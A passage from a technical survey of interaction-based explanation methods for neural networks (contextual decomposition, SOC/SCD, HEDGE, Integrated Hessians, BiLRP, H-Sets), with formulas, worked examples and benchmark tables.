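In CD, the own part is meant to measure what a phrase contributes by itself. Jin and colleagues argued that it does not, because it also changes with the surrounding words.

Jin and colleagues argue that the interaction score of two phrases means little if the score of one phrase already contains some influence of the other. They therefore require a phrase $p$ to have the same score in any two sentences $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ that contain it, $\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x})$, a property they call context independence.

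CD's score for a phrase depends on the surrounding words because its linearisation averages over cases in which those words are already present. For example, if a phrase adds 1 to the net input of a tanh, its linearised contribution depends on what the rest of the sentence adds.

| Added by the other words | Contribution of the phrase |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.482 |
| 0 | 0.762 |
| +2 | 0.396 |

The phrase receives less credit whenever the surrounding words push the tanh towards one of its flat ends. This is also why the interaction score was zero for the cell that held 1 from one word and −2 from another.

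The ReLU rule in ACD no longer uses the remainder, but the rule for the bias still does. If a group contributes 3 to a weighted sum with a bias of 2, its part is 5 when the other features contribute nothing and 4 when they contribute 3. In the LSTM version, words outside a phrase can also affect its score through the output gate, which is not divided.

### Whether independence is the right demand

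The argument from the interaction score supports a weaker condition than the one Jin and colleagues adopt. Measuring how "not" and "good" combine in one review requires a score for "good" that does not depend on "not", but the rest of the review can stay unchanged, as it does in the four-term difference. Jin and colleagues extend the condition to all the surrounding words because a hierarchy built from the bottom up may later join the phrase to any of them.

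In a restaurant review, "cold" is praise for the beer and a complaint about the soup. A context-independent score for "cold" has to be the same in both cases, so it can only describe the word's average effect. Jin and colleagues accept this and call hierarchical explanation a global explanation problem, meaning that the scores describe the model's general behaviour. The hierarchy can still explain a single prediction, because the effect of "beer" appears at the point where it joins "cold". But the score for "cold" alone does not show what the word did in that particular review.

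Context independence suits some purposes better than others. Scores used to extract rules should not depend on one sentence, because a rule such as "reviews with this phrase are positive" has to hold in any review. Jin and colleagues applied ACD's clustering to their own scores and recovered patterns from a network that classifies relations between people and organisations. One pattern was "a sister" followed by a person's name, which indicates that two people are siblings. CD's scores for the same sentence did not reveal this pattern.

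### Sampling the context

Jin and colleagues propose two methods that replace the words around a phrase with plausible alternatives and average the results. The simpler one, sampling and occlusion (SOC), needs only the model's output. It draws $K$ replacements for the $N$ words next to the phrase. For each new sentence $x^{(k)}$, it records how much the logit $s$ changes when padding tokens replace the phrase:

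$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[s\big(x^{(k)}\big) - s\big(x^{(k)}\setminus p\big)\Big].$$

To score "very" in "The film is very interesting" with one word of context on each side, SOC would replace "is" and "interesting" with other words, then compare the model's outputs with and without "very" masked. It would repeat this with other replacements and average the differences, as in ordinary occlusion but over many contexts. Each comparison uses the same context for both outputs, so a phrase that the model ignores always scores zero. SHAP with averages over the data, as described earlier, can give such a phrase a nonzero score.

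The replacements come from a bidirectional LSTM language model that Jin and colleagues trained on the classifier's training data. The model conditions on the phrase and the unmasked words, so "good" receives neighbours that usually go with it. In the main experiments, $N$ is 10 and $K$ is 20. Words farther away than $N$ stay in place, so the score is fully independent of context only when the window covers the whole sentence. Agreement with human labels rose with $N$ at first and then levelled off, as expected if words interact mostly with their neighbours. For the same window, padding the context gave much worse results than sampling it.

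The other method, sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD), does the averaging inside the network. Wherever CD would linearise an activation function $a$, SCD computes

$$\beta' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[a(h_k) - a(h_k - \beta)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the phrase's part of the input to the function and $h_k$ is the whole input in the $k$-th sampled sentence. Suppose the other words add −2, 0 and +2 equally often in the samples. A phrase that adds 1 then changes the tanh by 0.202, 0.762 and 0.031, and SCD assigns it the average, 0.332, in all three sentences.

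### Products under SCD

SCD also treats a product as a nonlinear function and compares it with and without the phrase. If the two factors are $\beta_1 + \gamma_1$ and $\beta_2 + \gamma_2$, the phrase receives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta_1+\gamma_1)\odot(\beta_2+\gamma_2) - \gamma_1\odot\gamma_2\big] = \beta_1\odot\beta_2 + \beta_1\odot\mathbb{E}[\gamma_2] + \mathbb{E}[\gamma_1]\odot\beta_2 .$$

Unlike CD, SCD assigns the cross-terms between the phrase and outside words to the phrase, but it uses their average value over the sampled contexts instead of their value in the actual sentence. The biases are part of $\gamma$ here, so SCD also assigns the phrase its products with the biases.

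In the "not good" cell, CD scored "good" at 0.702 and generalised CD scored it at 0.381. SCD multiplies the content of "good", 0.762, by the average value of the gate, which is 0.5 after "not" and 0.881 without it, so the score depends on how often the sampler puts "not" before "good". "Good" scores 0.526 if the sampler does this half the time and 0.656 if it does it one time in twenty, whether or not the review itself contains "not".

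The interaction score also changes. The pair scores 0.381, so with the more realistic sampler the interaction is 0.381 − 0.656, or −0.275, minus the score of "not". That score depends on which words the sampler places after "not", and should be close to zero if positive and negative words are equally common there. SCD can therefore detect a negation that works through a gate, unlike generalised CD. However, the size of the interaction now depends partly on a second model.

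### The comparison on film reviews

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on LSTMs and on BERT, a transformer that Google trained on general text and that others fine-tune for particular tasks. On the film reviews in SST-2, the two-class version of SST, they repeated the 2018 test of correlating word scores with a linear model's coefficients. They also correlated phrase scores with human annotators' sentiment ratings of the phrases, which they had not used to train the models.

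| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.223 | 0.408 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| Phrase fed in alone | 0.201 | 0.489 | 0.680 | 0.559 |
| GradSHAP | 0.507 | 0.599 | 0.702 | 0.540 |
| CD | 0.233 | 0.307 | 0.623 | 0.473 |
| ACD | 0.305 | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.186 |
| Contexts from the training data | 0.522 | 0.474 | 0.727 | 0.496 |
| SCD | 0.548 | 0.602 | 0.715 | 0.566 |
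| SOC | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.723 | 0.565 |

SCD and SOC have the highest phrase correlations on both models. As in 2018, the phrase labels favour context-free scores. Whether such correlations measure faithfulness to the model is a separate question.

Occlusion and SOC differ only in sampling, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence that sampling helps. Sampling raised the phrase correlation from 0.408 to 0.663 on BERT, but only from 0.490 to 0.565 on the LSTM. The gap between CD and SCD is harder to interpret because SCD also changes the rule for products. GradSHAP, which combines integrated gradients and SHAP, nearly equalled SCD on BERT phrases, even though it scores a phrase by adding up the scores of its words and its scores depend on context.

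Context dependence probably explains only part of CD's poor result on BERT. Jin and colleagues also averaged each word's scores over all its occurrences in 2,210 reviews, which should remove much of the influence of any one context. This closed about half of the gap between CD and SOC on words for the LSTM but only a third for BERT, where CD's correlation was still 0.364 against 0.628 for SOC. The rest of the gap may remain because Murdoch and colleagues designed CD's rules for LSTMs, and those rules may fit BERT's layers poorly.

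Sampling real sentences sometimes worked better than using a language model. The table row "contexts from the training data" shows the results of averaging over training sentences that contain the phrase. Across the three datasets, which also included Yelp and the relation data, this variant beat both SCD and SOC on words in four of six comparisons. On Yelp with the LSTM, its correlation was 0.909, compared with 0.779 for SCD. It did worse on phrases because many long phrases never occur in the training data. For those phrases, the method has no other contexts to average over, and its results are close to those of occlusion.

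The ranking changed again on the relation data. With BERT, plain occlusion scored 0.765 on words and SOC 0.798, while CD scored 0.005 and GradSHAP 0.297. Sampling had little effect there compared with the choice between occlusion and decomposition.

Jin and colleagues also repeated the trust test from the ACD study. For BERT's sentiment predictions, participants ranked SOC's explanations significantly higher than ACD's or GradSHAP's. For the LSTM that classified relations, participants preferred SCD to CD and to scoring the phrase by feeding it to the model alone.

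### Feeding in the phrase alone

Jin and colleagues also included the baseline missing from the 2018 tests, direct feed, which runs the model on the phrase alone. On LSTM phrases, direct feed scored 0.559, above CD's 0.473 and only 0.008 below SCD. On Yelp words with the LSTM, it beat both SCD and SOC.

Direct feeding fell behind other methods on BERT, scoring 0.489 on phrases. Jin and colleagues ran it by blocking attention to everything except the phrase and the special token that BERT uses for classification. BERT was fine-tuned on whole reviews, so its response to a fragment may be a poor guide to how it handles the same words in a sentence.

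To demonstrate this risk, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the usual reviews and also on isolated words with inverted labels. Its accuracy on reviews did not change, but the correlation for direct feeding fell to −0.38 on words and 0.09 on phrases. SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60 on words and 0.55 on phrases. The model is artificial. Direct feeding correctly described its response to isolated words, but that response was unrelated to how the model classified reviews.

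SOC only partly avoids the problem, since a sentence with a long run of padding tokens is also unlike anything in the training data. Jin and colleagues tried replacing the phrase with sampled words as well, but found no improvement.

### Costs, and an average that can mislead

With 20 samples, SOC runs the model 40 times for each phrase, plus the sampler, while CD needs a single pass. Scoring every phrase of a 40-word review would take 32,800 runs. A hierarchy requires scoring fewer phrases, but SOC still needs 40 runs for each pass of CD. Faults in the sampler also affect the scores. If it rarely produces negations, for instance, the score of "good" will hardly reflect them.

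SOC's inventors describe it as an average, but users do not always treat it that way. In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) exclude global explanations and use SOC to explain single predictions. They recommend SOC and SHAP over gradients and attention weights, based mainly on worked examples that they judged themselves. In one example, a BERT classifier wrongly labelled "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. SOC and SHAP both singled out "woman", and deleting that word lowered the probability of the label by 48 percentage points.

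Another of their examples suggests that the averaging can hide a word's dependence on its context. The classifier also labelled "Ann is in the kitchen" as misogynous. Deleting "Ann" lowered the probability by 40 points, and deleting "kitchen" lowered it by 24. SHAP gave both words a score of 0.27, but SOC gave "Ann" 0.28 and "kitchen" only 0.07. SOC replaces the name when it scores "kitchen", so one would expect this low score if "kitchen" mattered mostly next to a woman's name, although a single sentence is not enough to establish the cause.

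### A use in hate-speech classifiers

Averaging a phrase's score over different surrounding words is useful for some purposes. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* added the squared SOC score of every group name in a post to the training loss of a BERT classifier. In principle, this penalty discourages the classifier from reacting to a name by itself while still allowing it to react to hostile combinations of words that include the name. A penalty on occlusion scores also discourages it from reacting to those combinations.

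The main dataset was a sample of posts from the social network Gab. To count false positives, the researchers added 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned the same groups and that they assumed contained no hate speech. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall on the Gab posts, and the last column gives the percentage of articles that the classifier correctly labeled as not hate speech. The figures are averages over ten runs.

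| Training | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group names removed | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Occlusion penalty | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC penalty, weak | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC penalty, strong | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The strong SOC penalty reduced false alarms as much as removing the names did and lost less accuracy on Gab. To keep training time manageable, the researchers cut both the window and the number of samples to 5. An epoch still took almost 20 minutes, compared with 5 for ordinary training and under 13 with the occlusion penalty.

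Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment and got lower F1 scores on Gab for every method, though the weak SOC penalty again scored highest, at 64.2. On a new set of Twitter posts, both penalties helped greatly, but the occlusion penalty scored higher than the SOC penalty, at 69.1 against 66.4. Penalising group names therefore seems to help more reliably than sampling their contexts.

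### Splitting from the top

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, disagree with Jin and colleagues about context. They argue that an interaction between two phrases depends closely on the surrounding words, so they measure it with those words present. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and keeps splitting it until only single words remain. For each possible split into spans $j_1$ and $j_2$, it computes the four-term difference

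$$f(S \cup \{j_1, j_2\}) - f(S \cup \{j_1\}) - f(S \cup \{j_2\}) + f(S),$$

where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class and $S$ is a set of neighbouring spans that stay in the text. Padding replaces everything else. HEDGE takes a weighted average over the possible sets $S$, using only two neighbouring spans to limit the cost, and splits where the interaction is weakest. As printed, though, the rule picks the lowest signed value. It would therefore cut first between spans that work strongly against each other, and not where the interaction is closest to zero.

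HEDGE scores each span by feeding it to the model alone and subtracting the highest output for any other class from the output for the predicted class. It thus combines interactions that depend on the surrounding words with span scores that do not, and these scores carry the risks of feeding spans to the model in isolation.

Chen and colleagues tested the word scores by deleting the top 20% of words and measuring the fall in the predicted probability. For an LSTM on SST, the fall was 0.458 with HEDGE, 0.441 with occlusion and 0.384 with CD. They report that CD did worst. This is true for their longer IMDB reviews, but on SST KernelSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, did worse, at 0.360. CD's word scores leave out most interactions by design, which puts them at a disadvantage in a deletion test.

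Nine annotators guessed the LSTM's prediction for each of 100 reviews from the phrase of up to five words that a method scored as most important. They guessed correctly 89% of the time with HEDGE, 82% with occlusion and 68% with ACD. Chen and colleagues also tried building the tree from the bottom up and got worse results. They attribute this to the many small spans at the start, where errors in the interaction scores are larger and carry over into every later merge.

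HEDGE has no clear advantage over SOC. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) ran both on BERT in *PE*, a paper on a later method for building hierarchies. On film reviews, deleting the top-scoring words lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.111 with HEDGE and 0.110 with SOC. On a question dataset, the average drops were 0.074 with HEDGE and 0.081 with SOC. HEDGE was also slow, taking about 70 seconds to build the tree for one Yelp review. Like ACD, it can only group adjacent words, a restriction that Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the connecting rule in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*.

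## Measuring interactions with second derivatives, 2020 to 2026

HEDGE needs new runs of the model for every pair of phrases it compares. Derivatives can measure the interactions of all pairs of features at once, and the features don't have to be neighbours. The mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$, measures the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ by how fast the slope with respect to $x_1$ changes as $x_2$ changes. In an additive function, the slope with respect to $x_1$ does not depend on $x_2$, so the mixed derivative is zero. In the product $x_1x_2$, that slope is $x_2$, so the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. The matrix of all second derivatives is called the Hessian.

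The mixed derivative is the four-term difference for very small steps, divided by the product of the step sizes. Adding it up over the rectangle between the baseline and the input gives the full four-term difference:

$$I = \int_{x'_2}^{x_2}\int_{x'_1}^{x_1} \frac{\partial^2 f(u_1,u_2)}{\partial u_1\,\partial u_2}\,du_1\,du_2 .$$

For the product at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, the rectangle has an area of 6 and the derivative is 1, so $I = 6$.

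The derivative at a single point can differ greatly from this total. For $\tanh(x_1+x_2)$ at (3, 3) with a zero baseline, either feature alone brings the output to 0.995, so the second one adds almost nothing, and the interaction is −0.99. The mixed derivative at (3, 3) is only −0.00005, because the tanh is flat there and nearly all the curvature lies between the baseline and the input.

### Integrated gradients applied twice

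Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, deal with this by collecting second derivatives along the whole path from the baseline to the input. The integrated gradients score of feature $i$, written $\phi_i(x)$, is itself a function of the input. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to that score to measure how much each feature $j$ contributed to it.

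The first step is to differentiate $\phi_i$ with respect to another feature $x_j$:

$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j} = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

The factor $\alpha$ appears because a small change in $x_j$ moves a point partway along the path by only a fraction $\alpha$ of that change. The second step averages this slope along the path, at the points $x'+\beta(x-x')$. At each of these points, feature $i$ is only a fraction $\beta$ of its full distance from the baseline, which adds a factor $\beta$. The result is

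$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

The entries on the diagonal, $\Gamma_{ii}$, have an extra term, because $\phi_i$ also contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$ directly:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

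Completeness follows from the same property of integrated gradients. Each $\phi_i$ is zero at the baseline, so row $i$ of the matrix adds up to $\phi_i(x)$, and the whole matrix adds up to $f(x)-f(x')$. In practice, a sum over points on the path approximates the integrals. Janizek and colleagues needed fewer than 300 points in every problem they tried, and often about 50.

They illustrate the method with a network trained on the XOR function, which is high when exactly one of two features is on. With both features on, the output is the same as at the zero baseline, and integrated gradients give both features a score of 0. Integrated Hessians give each feature 5.48 on the diagonal and −5.48 in each of the two mixed entries, which shows that the features cancel each other. The Hessian at the input misses this interaction because the network is flat at all four possible inputs.

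### Half of a product on the diagonal

For $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, the integrated gradients score of $x_1$ is $x_1x_2/2$, or 3. Applying integrated gradients again, to the function $x_1x_2/2$, gives 1.5 to each feature. The score of $x_2$ splits the same way.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_2$ | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The matrix entries sum to 6, as completeness requires, but the two mixed entries together account for only 3. Janizek and colleagues interpret a diagonal entry as a feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions with all the others, so they would assign $x_1$ a main effect of 1.5, even though $x_1$ does not change the output by itself.

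Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call a function a pure interaction of a set of features if it depends on all of them and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. They argue that a method that scores pairs should assign a pure interaction of two features entirely to the pair. Integrated Hessians do not meet this requirement. For a product of powers $x_1^{m_1}x_2^{m_2}$ with a zero baseline, they assign the pair a share of $2m_1m_2/(m_1+m_2)^2$ and feature $i$ a share of $m_i^2/(m_1+m_2)^2$. The pair therefore receives half the output when the powers are equal and less when they differ. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, 98% of the output appears as a main effect of $x_1$ and only 2% as an interaction.

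The diagonal entry for $x_1$ can be read as the part of the score $x_1x_2/2$ that comes from $x_1$. That part is half, because the score depends equally on $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it is not the effect $x_1$ would have alone. The same problem distorts sizes when main effects do exist. For example, XOR can be written as $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$. At (1, 1), its separate effects are 1 and 1 and its interaction is −2, while Integrated Hessians gives 0.5 and 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 in each mixed entry. The signs are right, but each diagonal entry is half the corresponding separate effect, and the two mixed entries add up to half the interaction.

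Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's alternative, the augmented Integrated Hessian, first gives every feature its separate effect and every pair its four-term difference. It then applies Integrated Hessians only to the remainder, which comes from interactions of three or more features. For a model with two features, the method needs no derivatives. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also propose Sum of Powers, which never assigns any part of a larger interaction to single features. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the augmented method gives two ninths of the output to each pair and one ninth to each feature, while Sum of Powers gives a third to each pair.

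A theorem in the same paper makes these small examples relevant to real networks. If a method's scores add when models are added, and the method satisfies a continuity condition, then its treatment of products of powers determines its scores for every analytic function, including networks with sigmoid or tanh units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn don't think one treatment is best for every purpose. They suggest Sum of Powers for finding strong interactions of a given size, and a recursive method when smaller interactions matter too.

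### Networks made of flat pieces

A more basic problem is that a ReLU network's graph consists of flat pieces, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the edges between the pieces, where they do not exist. For example, with a zero baseline, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 if either feature is missing, so the interaction is 1. A program that computes second derivatives will get zero at almost every point and report no interaction. Completeness also fails, because only the first-order terms on the diagonal remain, and they sum to 0.31 instead of 1.

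Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network, without retraining it, with the SoftPlus function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, where $\beta$ now controls how sharp the bend is. (Their paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would reverse the curve.) With $\beta = 10$, SoftPlus differs from the ReLU by at most 0.07. The second derivative becomes a narrow bump around the bend, which the sum along the path can capture. As $\beta$ grows, the matrix for the unit above approaches 0.33 in each diagonal entry and 0.17 in each mixed entry. Completeness holds again, but only 35% of a pure interaction appears in the mixed entries.

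A smaller $\beta$ makes the network smoother, which can reduce the number of points needed but also makes the network less like the original. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most with $\beta^2$. Smoother networks also converged faster in their tests with five and ten layers. They cite a proof that the replacement hardly changes a model's outputs and first-order attributions, but the second derivatives do depend on $\beta$, since the height of each bump is proportional to it. Transformers such as DistilBERT don't need the replacement because their activation function is already smooth.

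### Tests of Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten features. The label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions, drawn from the 45 possible pairs. In separate runs, each interaction was the product of the two features, the larger or smaller of them, or the tanh or cosine of their sum. A network trained on these data explained over 99% of the variance. The researchers then ranked the interactions with each method, used random noise to scramble the top-ranked ones in the labels, and retrained the network. A better ranking should make the error grow faster.

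For all five kinds of interaction, the error grew faster with Integrated Hessians than with CD, the Hessian at the input, a method based on first-layer weights, or ArchDetect, which squares the four-term difference and averages it over two settings of the other features. Two Shapley-type indices did about as well as Integrated Hessians but took much longer. An approximate version of one index would have needed an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Janizek and colleagues give the errors only as curves.

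This test depends only on how a method ranks the pairs. If a method reports every product at half its size, the ranking stays the same, so the test cannot detect the problem with the diagonal. The labels also contained no interactions among three features, which Integrated Hessians would have had to divide among pairs and single features.

The choice of ArchDetect as the comparison resulted from a dispute. ArchDetect's inventors had compared Integrated Hessians with ArchAttribute, the second half of their method. Janizek and colleagues argue that this was unfair because ArchAttribute measures everything a group of features contributes, including each feature's separate effect.

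On simulated products, averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data, which Janizek and colleagues call Expected Hessians, gave a better ranking than either of the two single baselines tested.

They also used the method to compare two sentiment models on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, which was 91% accurate, classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A small convolutional network, which was 82% accurate, classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence and showed mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In DistilBERT, the four adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" interacted positively with one another. As with the probabilities discussed earlier, this partly reflects a flat output scale. DistilBERT already classified "a bad movie" as negative with 99.81% confidence,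 and using all four adjectives raised that only to 99.84%.

The best outside check came from a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, trained on 12,362 samples. Integrated Hessians showed a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin. Additional data from outside the model also showed that the two drugs work less well together than their separate effects suggest (p = 0.0002).

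### Similarity scores

Second derivatives work best for models that compare two inputs. A search engine may turn a query and a document into vectors, or embeddings, and score their similarity by the dot product. CLIP, a family of models that match pictures to captions, does the same with an image encoder $g$ and a text encoder $h$:

$$f(a,b) = \sum_k g_k(a)\,h_k(b).$$

Every term is a product of something computed from one input and something computed from the other. The mixed derivative between feature $i$ of $a$ and feature $j$ of $b$ is therefore

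$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a_i\,\partial b_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial b_j}.$$

This formula needs only the first derivatives of each encoder, so ReLU units cause no trouble.

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) begins with a baseline method that multiplies this derivative by the two feature values, $a_i$ and $b_j$. For ReLU encoders without biases, these products add up exactly to the similarity score. Doubling the input to such an encoder doubles its output, and gradient times input, summed over the input features, equals each component of the embedding.

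Gradients in deep networks are noisy, however, so Eberle and colleagues replace them with relevance propagation. Their method, BiLRP, propagates each component $k$ of the embedding back to the features of both inputs, multiplies the two sets of relevance scores, and adds up the results:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k R_i\big(g_k\big)\,R_j\big(h_k\big).$$

In the BiLRP paper, both inputs pass through the same encoder. The propagation rule is the usual one for sums, except that it gives extra weight to positive connections. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how much, and at $\gamma = 0$ BiLRP is the same as the baseline method.

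To test it, they trained a network to count the matching digits in two sequences of six digits. Since the network learned the task almost perfectly, the matching pairs are the correct explanation. The baseline method found them but also gave negative scores to some other pairs. BiLRP with $\gamma = 0.09$ removed most of these errors and came closest to the correct explanation on average. The best value of $\gamma$ was small but not zero, so it has to be tuned, and most real tasks have no known correct explanation to tune it against.

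Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to examine how VGG-16, an image classifier, represents faces. When they compared photographs using the last layer of features, the similarity came almost entirely from the eyes or nose, whereas at an earlier layer it came from a larger part of the face. They suspected that the last layer had lost information needed to tell people apart. Classifiers trained on the two layers supported this. On a set of 605 people, accuracy was 62% with the earlier layer and 19% with the last one.

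BiLRP also exposed matches that had little to do with the intended subject. The network scored video frames of a footballer taking a corner kick as similar partly because of the motionless corner flag. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) later used BiLRP to inspect image representations learned without labels. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) extended it to transformers with propagation rules for their layers, and noted that the scores for pairs are only as reliable as the relevance propagation used to compute them.

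### A separate path for each input

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, use integrated gradients for the same purpose. They average the derivatives of each encoder along its own path, from a reference input such as a row of padding tokens to the actual text. With $r_a$ and $r_b$ for the references and $J^a$ and $J^b$ for the averaged derivatives, the score of a pair is

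$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j .$$

These scores add up to the four-term difference between the two inputs and their references. The separate paths also avoid the problem with the diagonal because they cover the whole rectangle of combinations, while Integrated Hessians move all features along a single line. If each encoder returns its input, then $f = ab$, and at (2, 3) with zero references the only score is 2 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 6, so the pair receives the whole product. Interactions within one text are still divided among its words, as in ordinary integrated gradients.

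The four-term difference equals the similarity score only if every comparison with a reference scores zero. Möller and colleagues ensured this by subtracting the reference's embedding from all other embeddings. They also replaced cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of the embeddings, with the plain dot product, and then retrained the models. They describe the resulting drop in performance as modest. Their best model's correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect. But both figures are for cosine similarity. With the dot product, which is the score the method explains, the adjusted model reached only 82.6.

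In one example, the model matched "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. A small number of such pairs does not reliably explain a score. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the top 5% of word-piece pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The deviation fell below 5 percentage points only when at least 78% of all word-piece pairs were included. The number of points needed on the path depends on the layer. In the same model, 50 points were enough to explain a late layer to within about 0.005, while the scores for the earliest layers had not converged after 2,500.

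Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended the method to any two differentiable encoders and removed the need for retraining. They use a black image and a row of padding tokens as references and assume that both have a similarity close to zero with everything else. If that assumption fails, the attributions still add up to the four-term difference, but not to the model's similarity score. The method also requires the encoders to be separate, because the formula no longer factorises if one encoder has access to the other's input.

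The method scores each pair of a word piece and an image patch. A user can select a phrase in the caption and see which parts of the image it matched. A single heat map of the overall similarity cannot show this. Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP models match objects to the right words and lower the score for mismatches. This ability varied widely between kinds of object and changed markedly on images unlike the training data. Errors typically came from unusual scenes and from objects that often appear together.

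### More than two features

Integrated gradients can be applied more than twice. Butler and colleagues treat attribution as an operator $A_i$ that turns one function into another, so that $A_iA_jf$ is the matrix of Integrated Hessians and $A_iA_jA_kf$ gives scores for triples. Summing the scores over one index gives the scores of the next lower order. In an additive model, every score with two different indices is zero.

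Butler and colleagues tested this on a known function of eight features that summed two single features, one product of two features and two products of three. They fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to 500 noisy samples of the function. They judged from plots that the second- and third-order scores showed the expected pairs and triples, but reported no error rate. They also explained the predicted prices of three houses in Taipei, where distance to the metro, latitude and the number of nearby shops seemed to act jointly. This example only illustrates the method, because it covers three houses and the true interactions between features are unknown.

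The problem with the diagonal gets worse at higher orders. For a product of $n$ features with a zero baseline, each application of the operator splits the output equally among the $n$ features. After $n$ applications, the entries in which every feature appears once together make up $n!/n^n$ of the output. That is half for two features, 22% for three and 9% for four. The rest is in entries with repeated indices, such as $A_1A_1A_2f$. Butler and colleagues say that the difference between $A_1A_1A_2f$ and $A_1A_2A_2f$ is hard to picture, and suggest adding such entries together.

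The number of pixel pairs is the first obstacle for images, since even a small photograph has billions. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives only to find groups of pixels, and scores the groups with a different method. A segmentation program first divides the image into regions. Within a region, H-Sets starts from the pixel with the highest integrated gradients score and adds pixels whose mixed derivative with it exceeds a threshold. It then repeats the search from the new pixels until the group reaches a maximum size, which is 2,000 pixels for ImageNet photographs. The explanation consists of five such groups.

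Mehrotra and colleagues found that SoftPlus produced noisy interactions in image classifiers and replaced the ReLU with a different function. As printed, the function's formula jumps from 1 to 0 at zero, although they call it smoother. The threshold accepts only positive derivatives, so H-Sets cannot add a pixel on the grounds that it suppresses another pixel's effect.

To score a group of pixels, H-Sets takes the absolute value of the output's slope in the direction of those pixels, averages it along the path from the baseline, and adds up the results for random subsets of the group. The paper presents this as a measure of joint influence without the individual effects, but a group can get a positive score without any interaction. For the additive function $x_1+x_2$, for example, the slope in the direction of both features is not zero. The score is closer to a total contribution, which Janizek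 and colleagues had refused to compare with their own measure.

The main test replaced the highest-scoring pixels in 1,000 correctly classified images and measured the loss of accuracy. The table gives the results first for ImageNet photographs and then for CUB, a collection of bird pictures. Higher values are better. Archipelago combines ArchDetect and ArchAttribute, and MoXI uses Shapley-type interactions between image patches.

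| Network | Integrated gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.13, 0.61 | 0.27, 0.06 | 0.32, 0.58 | 0.34, 0.65 |
| ResNet | 0.23, 0.61 | 0.21, 0.55 | 0.19, 0.58 | 0.26, 0.63 |
| DenseNet | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.49 | 0.35, 0.55 | 0.38, 0.65 |
| MobileNet | 0.06, 0.56 | 0.24, 0.20 | 0.33, 0.59 | 0.37, 0.60 |

H-Sets came first in every case, though often by a small margin. On the bird pictures, plain integrated gradients beat both other interaction methods on three of the four networks. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with a quarter of a second or less for integrated gradients.

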